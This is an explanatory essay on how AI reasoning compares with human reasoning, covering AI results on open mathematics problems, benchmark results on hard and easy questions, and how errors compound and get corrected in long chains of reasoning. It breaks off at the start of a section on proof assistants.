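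Deutsch attributes most differences between people to software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. He mentions someone who would like to speak Mandarin and has an adequate brain for it, but will never want it enough to do the work. If he is right, designed systems gain even more, because one program may be able to acquire another's skill by copying a file. Bostrom cautions that this works only between systems that store knowledge in compatible forms.

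### Narrow communication and abstraction

In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) gives a reason to think that removing a limit could make a reasoner worse. Lawrence defines a mind's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. A desktop computer that does 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has an embodiment factor of 10. For a person, Lawrence uses 10¹⁸ operations a second, a rough estimate of what simulating a brain would take, and 100 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶. In slides for a July 2026 talk, Lawrence (2026) estimates that communicating one second's computation would take a computer 20 minutes and a person 5 billion years. These estimates are very uncertain, but even if the human figure were a million times too high, it would still be far larger than the computer's.

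Because people can share so little of what they compute, they have to choose carefully what to express and rely on others to work out the rest. Lawrence gives the example of someone who comes home to a grieving partner and, without a word, goes to make the partner's favourite hot drink. When the partner hears the kettle, they understand that the other person knows what has happened. This works only because each has a detailed mental model of the other. According to Genewein and colleagues, Lawrence believes that limited communication also forces people to form abstractions about the world. A machine with fast connections might never need such abstractions, and so might never learn to form them.

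This objection challenges the premise that engineers can remove the restrictions without losing anything. It concerns generalisation more than precision, because leaving out detail lets a rule apply to new cases.

One reply is that machines can learn abstractions from people, since human language is full of them. In the talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence said that a computer could not understand the depth of a six-word story often credited to Ernest Hemingway, "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." Today's language models readily explain what it implies, but this is weak evidence that they could form such abstractions themselves, because their training data contains many explanations of the story. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data helps to some degree, but say it is unclear whether it is enough.

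Engineers can also impose a narrow channel on purpose, for instance by making one layer of a neural network too small to pass on every detail, so that training favours keeping what matters most. Unlike people, who cannot change the channel they have, designers can try different widths and keep the one that works best. Lawrence's objection therefore shows that removing human limits is not automatically an improvement, and that designers may have to find out which ones to put back, but it does not show that designed systems must generalise worse.

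### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), deny that engineers could even match human intelligence. They argue that the only way to do so would be to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can build such models of complex systems. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible in the same strict sense as a perpetual motion machine, or a program that determines, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

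In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) disputes nearly every step. He argues that emulating a brain means reproducing its procedures in detail, but AI researchers need only a system that gets similar results, perhaps in a completely different way. Such a system also does not need perfect models of the world. People act on incomplete models all the time, and could not act if they had to take everything into account.

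Rapaport also distinguishes between what nobody currently knows how to model and what nobody could ever model. The book draws a conclusion about all possible mathematics from evidence about existing mathematics. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about brains. They reply that modelling brains would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

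Deutsch's universality principle also counts against them. In an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could in principle emulate any physical process to any level of detail. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics. If the principle is correct, the obstacles to emulating a brain, however severe, are practical rather than mathematical.

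Experience with language models also weakens the argument. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models still make mistakes, but they can hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers built them without a mathematical model of the brain.

### Room above the human level

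None of these objections shows that human reasoning is the best possible. Any improvement would be enough to surpass it, so a system that matched people but made fewer random errors would already do so. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems working together are counted. They expect diminishing returns or limits on computing power to stop it eventually, but do not say at what level. Sotala also calls the extent of the advantages an open question.

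*Plenty of Room Above Us* goes further, suggesting that machines could in principle surpass people at general reasoning by as wide a margin as they do at arithmetic. But arithmetic is a special case, because the numbers in a sum contain everything needed to find the answer. In the card game, the evidence itself is weak. People lose 29% of each card's information to random error, so a player who lost none would get only about 1.4 times as much from each card. Removing people's biases would help a little more, and after that a player could improve only by seeing more cards.

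## How current systems compare with people on hard and on easy problems

AI made its most striking advances of 2026 on problems in pure mathematics, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Such problems contain all the information needed to settle them. In the same year, researchers still found pictures in which models from several companies miscounted the coffee mugs.

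### Open problems in mathematics

In the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10-by-10 grid, 180 pairs of points are one step apart, but 288 pairs are √5 steps apart (one step in one direction and two in the other). Shrinking the grid so that these 288 pairs are one unit apart therefore gives more unit distances. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, Erdős got *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. That exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same happens for every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

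Erdős's grid consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Adding a number of magnitude 1 to any point moves it exactly one unit, so a number system with more numbers of magnitude 1 gives each point more partners one unit away. The model replaced Erdős's single system with an infinite sequence of larger ones. A system of size *f* has *n* points, where *n* is roughly *A* to the power *f*, and each point has about *B* to the power *f* partners, with *A* and *B* fixed and greater than 1. Each point therefore has about *n* to the power log *B*/log *A* partners. That power doesn't change as *n* grows, so the exponent for the total number of pairs stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

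Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the presentation. The nine authors checked the proof and wrote a shorter one. The model had controlled the behaviour of many primes in each system, but one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime was enough. Their version gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin soon raised it to 1.014. Nobody has proved an upper limit below 4/3, so the true exponent is still unknown. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. The Lean version is 14,831 lines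 long and takes only two earlier theorems as given.

Most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried seriously to disprove it. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, points out that disproving it also required someone who thought Erdős's grid was worth generalising and knew a specialised part of number theory well enough to complete the proof. The model had that knowledge, and it persisted with an approach that a person might have dismissed as a waste of time.

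The Jacobian conjecture is that if polynomial formulas move every point of a space and change volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the move. By July 2026, a counterexample that came from work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. People hardly needed to trust the model, because anyone with algebra software can calculate the factor and confirm that two different points end up in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

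The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, language models that use tools and work without step-by-step instructions, found the proof in 88 hours. How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, as Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. They wrote it with a lot of help from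 AI, and it also has a version that a computer can check.

AI has sometimes extended a human method without answering the question that motivated it. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians can combine two solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions to make a third. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit, and a finite list of record curves can't settle the question.

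Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine who checked the unit distance result, at first thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since a machine might do that by trying many things until it got lucky. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest string of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. A solver missing a hint of *k* bits can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so finding the proof takes roughly 2ᵏ steps plus the time to work out the rest. By this measure, ten thousand agents searching at once can make up for only about 13 more missing bits than one agent can. A better sense of where to look would therefore help much more than extra agents.

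Gowers suspects that the unit distance counterexample needed fairly few hints and that some human proofs needed many more. So in May it was possible that AI had an advantage only in certain styles of problem, although Gowers bet that progress would continue. The bet looks good so far, based on results that are not counterexamples. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Lean version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and AI has also proved conjectures in complexity theory.

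### Research calculations in physics

Announcements like these cover the problems AI solved but not how many it tried. For a more representative sample, *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics to supply the hardest calculations they could, with unpublished answers that nobody could guess. They collected 50, and kept problems even if AI could solve them. One problem is to find the four-dimensional counterpart of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. A co-author of the original calculation needed about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do it without AI would have needed several.

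Five agents attempted every problem once, with web search, the ability to run code and no human hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46 and the other three between 21 and 34. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers, yet Astra and Opus both got 46 without web search, so they must have memorised much of the literature.

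Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems. When the specialists rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. But they rechecked only the problems where Astra's answer differed from theirs, so they would have missed any mistake they shared with it. Astra's one remaining failure was a problem in which the solver is given a curve and must find the differential equation that produced it. The person who sets such a problem starts from the equation, and so knows something that the solver has to guess. None of the other agents solved it either.

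Among the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 failed to generalise, applying the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem without adapting them. GLM also lacked precision. It got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems and carried the mistake through the rest.

No physicist took the whole test, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of it. The comparison with people therefore rests on estimates of how long specialists would take. It also covers only a late stage of research, after someone has turned a vague question into a definite calculation. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, not measurement, that agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier version when stuck.

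Human mistakes distort other tests too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI, and found that the reference answers to 16 of them were wrong or physically impossible. A flawless reasoner marked against those answers would score about 84%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also had experts re-mark the answers, and concluded that several evaluations were broken and that models were near the maximum score on leading benchmarks.

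### Questions that most people find easy

Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions that most people can answer with common sense or by looking. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd.

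Of the eighteen models tested, the top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to solve every variant in a problem family on every try, the same five averaged 86%, and one of the weaker models fell to 19%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. More time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, perhaps because written steps can correct a faulty inference but cannot recover a detail the model missed in the image.

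The same weakness can appear in a hard exam. A Korea Times reporter gave AI tools 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which students spend years preparing for (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). Opus 5.5 got them all right, in under five minutes by its own estimate. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right. It answered one geometry question wrong and left two others blank because it could not read a chart and a graph.

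*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models and three people on 85 similar visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or enclosed regions. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

The three people still made mistakes. A person who is 96.1% accurate and errs at random would get four such puzzles in a row right only 85% of the time, so a consistency score of 86% does not by itself show that the best models are less consistent than people. To compare them, researchers would have to give people the same questions and variants several times.

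Mathematics shows a similar contrast between hard and easy questions. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest American contests for high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A year earlier, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had matched the top 0.1% of high school students on the AIME but could not play noughts and crosses. Contest papers are hard for most of the children who sit them, so a score just under 75% might still beat the typical nine-year-old's. Even so, these results show that a model's score on a hard test is a poor guide to its score on one that people find much easier.

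### What averages and best results hide

The top models on Humanity's First Exam reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so most of their errors seem to be intermittent. Suppose one model always misses the same three questions out of a hundred, while another has a 3% chance of missing each question on every attempt. Both average 97%. If each model answers every question four times, the second will almost certainly get each question right at least once, but it will be right all four times on only about 89 questions, compared with 97 for the first.

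An average score also doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. If a tenth of the questions on a test are visual, a model that gets 79% of those right and 99% of the text questions right will score 97% overall. Someone who mostly sends the model pictures will get a wrong answer about one time in five.

Best results also leave out failed attempts. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes search, they used about a hundred years of agent time. Almost all of their attempts could fail, because one correct proof was enough and a computer could recognise it. A person who asks a model to read a chart usually gets one attempt and has no such check. This explains how AI can solve problems that nobody else has solved while remaining unreliable on much easier ones.

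### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect this pattern. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call an intelligence strange to the extent that it differs from ours. AI differs from the brain in its architecture and history, so it is likely to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, even within a single field.

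Software that recognises objects in pictures can completely mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Critics have concluded that it never learned what the objects are, but experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others suggest that it responds consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

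They also argue that a good result on an IQ test may go along with other abilities in people, but that we have no reason to assume it does in a machine. Like Kevin Kelly, they reject a single scale of intelligence. Their reason is that equally plausible ways of weighting the tasks would give very different totals.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers some evidence that what makes a question difficult differs between people and models. It compared language models with five French speakers on quiz questions at three levels of difficulty. People scored higher on the topics that models found hardest, partly because the researchers chose those topics for being hard for models. That choice does not explain why, within those topics, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions while the models stayed close to random guessing at every level. The researchers suggest that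 a question's difficulty for a model may depend on how much the model's training data contains about the topic.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep outperforming AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, but this does not follow from the rest of their account. Different designs will fail in different places, but a machine can make bizarre errors on a task and still make fewer errors than people do. One competitor can be better at every skill even if no single scale ranks them, as Felten's comparison with baseball players showed.

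### Whether the gaps are closing

The unevenness may instead be temporary. Google says that leading models improved significantly on Humanity's First Exam in the six months before its release, and the best now get nearly all of it right on a single try. If developers fix weaknesses as people discover them, the remaining ones should become rarer and harder to find.

However, the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions makes some of this progress hard to interpret. A model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time has a 19% chance of getting it wrong at least once in four attempts, which is enough to make the question eligible. The same model will then get it right 95% of the time without having improved. Questions could also qualify because a smaller model, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had got them wrong, so the best models may never have had trouble with them.

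New models can also bring back old weaknesses. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a failing that seemed to be in the past. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement. Humanity's First Exam would not detect the problem because its questions are short and have definite answers.

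The newest results therefore support a limited version of the optimistic view. The best models now rarely fail short, easy questions in text, but they still make more mistakes with pictures and do not succeed every time. A fixed exam cannot show whether models have fewer weaknesses or just different ones that nobody has tested yet. A more informative measure would be how long people take to find a new easy question that a leading model gets wrong. Google is running a public competition to collect such questions until 15 December, and it would be useful if it published the number of failed attempts per success alongside the winners.

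## How errors build up in long chains of reasoning, and how they are corrected

A reasoner that answers 97% of short questions correctly will, more often than not, make at least one mistake in 23 questions. This hardly matters if the questions are separate, because about 22 of the answers will be right. But in a proof or a long calculation, each step uses earlier results, so one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

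### The compounding law

If each step in a chain of reasoning is independently right with probability *p* and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, a chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, succeeds about 37% of the time.

If each step is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of *n* steps is entirely correct is *p*ⁿ. This chance falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. When the error rate per step, *e*, is small, the 50% point comes at roughly 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of chain a reasoner can complete with the same chance of success.

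Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of short questions, but it lets a reasoner complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the length of the tasks AI can complete could keep growing exponentially even as gains in accuracy per step shrink.

By the same formula, chains of reasoning must be much shorter when high reliability is required. A reasoner that is right 99.9% of the time per step has a 99% chance of success over only ten steps. To have the same chance over 100 steps, it needs an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

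The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he called the current type of language model "doomed" on a slide. That conclusion depends on mistakes going uncorrected. A reasoner that finds and repairs its errors can do far better than *p*ⁿ.

### Voting

One way to correct errors is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and each is wrong with probability *e*, exactly two are wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), and all three with probability *e*³. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability at most 3*e*² − 2*e*³, which reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Tripling the work thus raises the length at which a chain has an even chance of being free of errors from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting helps only if *e* is below one half, since above that the majority is wrong more often than a single attempt.

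The timing of the vote also matters. A reasoner could vote after every step, or work through the whole chain three times and compare only the final answers. The table assumes a 1% error rate per step and that at least two of the three attempts must be right.

| Method | Longest chain with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22 steps |
| Three full attempts, one vote at the end | 34 steps |
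| Three attempts at each step, a vote after each | 749 steps |

Voting at the end does little because each attempt has already had many chances to go wrong. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn.

Counting votes can also go wrong. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be reliable even if every part is unreliable, including the parts that correct errors. Suppose a component outputs the majority of its three inputs but gives the opposite answer with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When each layer of these components passes its outputs to the next, the error rate settles at a low level if ε is below 1/6 and the first inputs are accurate enough. With ε at 1%, it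 settles at about 1.03%, however many layers there are. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate moves towards 50% and the signal is eventually lost.

But keeping the three inputs independent requires separate copies of everything that came before, so the network triples in size with each layer. Von Neumann also designed a scheme that needs fewer components, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal. Even with this scheme, he estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors, if its components failed once in 200 operations.

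### Shared errors

These calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a reasoner errs on 1% of steps, and that on a tenth of those (0.1% of all steps) every attempt makes the same mistake. A majority vote among three attempts reduces the error rate to about 0.12%, but adding more attempts can't reduce it below 0.1%, so the even-odds length can't exceed 693 steps. If errors were independent, more attempts could extend that length without limit.

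Repeated attempts by the same AI model share many errors. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, has AI agents attempt each software task about six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A majority vote could help only with the remaining third, and only where GPT-5 succeeded more than half the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

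Using different models or methods can reduce shared errors, as long as the models did not learn the same mistake from similar training data. A verifier, which checks each step independently of whatever produced it, can also reduce errors. If it catches 90% of them and the reasoner then redoes those steps correctly, the error rate falls by a factor of ten. In some kinds of reasoning, such as formal proofs, a program can catch practically every invalid step. A model that rereads its own work is a weaker check, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also cause the model to miss it.

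### Models that repeat their own mistakes

The compounding law also assumes that step 100 is as easy to get right as step 1. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, models without written reasoning became less accurate as the task went on. The length of the text might have made the task harder, or earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely.

To find out, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing varying numbers of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, but models with over 200 billion adjustable numbers were almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, even in those large models, and more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training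 teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Telling the models to check their answers only partly solved the problem. Deleting the earlier turns helped, and so did written reasoning. At turn 100, reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as they were after a correct history.

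Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding law, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per addition. All these models are from 2025. The task is much simpler than real work, which also requires deciding what to do next.

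### Puzzles with thousands of moves

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, took failures on long chains as evidence of a deeper limit. They tested models on four kinds of puzzle, adding pieces to make each one harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better when there were few pieces, but the reasoning models did better as pieces were added. With still more pieces, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that written reasoning delays the collapse but does not remove the underlying limitation.

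Compounding errors could produce the same pattern in the Tower of Hanoi. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the chain. A reasoner that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time, even though no single move is harder. Sinha and colleagues favour this kind of explanation because the models followed the right plan for many moves before they went wrong.

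A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also argues that some of the solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on those did not measure the model's ability. It adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but a river-crossing puzzle that needs only a few crossings may take a lot of searching to solve.

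These objections undermine the claim that the models could not reason, but they do not show that the models were precise. The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that generates the moves, so that understanding a method can be tested separately from carrying it out. A model that can write the program but cannot make the moves has generalised correctly but lacks precision.

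Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used error correction to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their system gave each move to a new agent, which received the rule for choosing moves and the current position but not the history of earlier moves. It then collected answers for that move until one was ahead by three votes.

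If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins such a vote with probability 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ), where *p* is the chance that an agent answers correctly and *k* is the lead required. If agents are right 99% of the time, a lead of three gives about one error in a million steps, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% for about a third more work. Nearly all the cost of the actual run came from the first three votes on each step, because few steps needed more.

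A few steps needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the agents made some of the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers often contain mistakes.

The experiment shows that a large number of steps is no obstacle in itself, but the Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A ten-line computer program could have solved the puzzle, and the agents received the rule, so they had nothing to discover. A short description of the disks contained everything they needed for the next move, and each position had one correct move, so the system could count identical answers as votes. In a research proof, two good attempts may go in different directions, which splits the vote. The hardest step is often finding a plan, and voting will select a bad plan if every agent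 prefers it.

### Task length in human time

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds in half of its attempts. For most tasks, METR times skilled professionals, and for the rest it uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. It then runs the agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the agent's working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

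*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the length of task each model could complete, measured by the time a person would take: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure could have been from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The models still fell short of people on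 work that called for judgement.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doublings are also not all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

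Agents do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of the length that benchmark results would predict. Part of the gap may arise because METR timed people who were new to each task and so took longer than a company's own staff would. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

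### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding law to METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute, with minutes measured in human working time. If this rate is constant, the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 25% chance of success on an 80-hour task, 80% on a task of about 13 hours and 99% on a 35-minute task.

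The blogger Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ), where *t* is the length of the task, λ sets the scale, and *k* controls how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people, and accepts that the original hypothesis was probably wrong. With these values, on tasks ten times as long as their own 50% horizon, people would succeed about 20% of the time and AI agents about 6%, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard rate.

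But a lower *k* makes performance on short tasks worse. With a *k* of 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about two minutes or less. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task AI can do with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires at least that level of reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

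Zhao argues that curves like these cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Its overall chance of success falls by 28% over the first hour, but by only about 8% per hour between four and eight hours. The risk seems to fall with length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the kind that suits the agent. The OpenAI figures have the same shallow slope. Success fell from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, whereas a constant hazard rate would have cut it to about 21%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run finished models.

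Zhao solves this by looking at repeated attempts. With a constant hazard rate, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally demanding two-hour task. If the risk fell as a task went on, the second hour of the long task would be safer than starting afresh, so the agent would succeed at the long task more often than it succeeded twice at the short one. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. For the five most capable models in the older set of tasks, the evidence suggested a rising risk. In the newer set, the rise disappeared when Zhao included only tasks on which METR had timed people.

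Even a rise would not prove that agents' mistakes build on one another, because difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time people need. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums. Ord's warning about high reliability follows from the overall curve, whichever explanation is right.

### People following long procedures

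People also make errors in long routine procedures, and checking helps them too. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann estimated how often power-plant staff skip an item in written instructions. For long lists, they put the rate at about 1% per item if people do not tick items off and 0.3% if they do. At those rates, the chance of skipping nothing in a 100-item list is 37% without ticking and 74% with it. They also estimated that a second person who checks routine work misses about one error in ten. If the checker's lapses are independent of the first person's, adding a checker cuts the 0.3% rate to 0.03% and raises the chance of skipping nothing from 74% to 97%.

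GPT-5's error rate of 0.01% per addition in 2025 was already about a thirtieth of the rate for a person with a ticked checklist, and about a third of the rate for the person and checker together. This comparison is rough, because the checklist figures rest partly on expert judgement and skipping an item is a different kind of error from getting a sum wrong. People have an advantage when the errors are easy to notice. In the ARC-AGI-3 games described earlier, they corrected all but two of their 136 unintended actions.

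The way people check their work affects how many errors remain. In a 2011 data-entry experiment, Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace had some people type everything twice while software flagged any differences, and others type it once and check it by eye. The group that checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors. People seldom hit the same wrong key twice in the same place, but when they read over finished work they tend to see what they expect.

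## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves unchecked

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check every step of a proof mechanically, just as the software in the data-entry experiment compared two typed copies.

### How a proof assistant works

The user writes the statement in a formal language, where every expression has exactly one meaning, and then gives a proof using only steps the rules permit. In Lean, the argument that Socrates is mortal takes seven lines.

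| Line of Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
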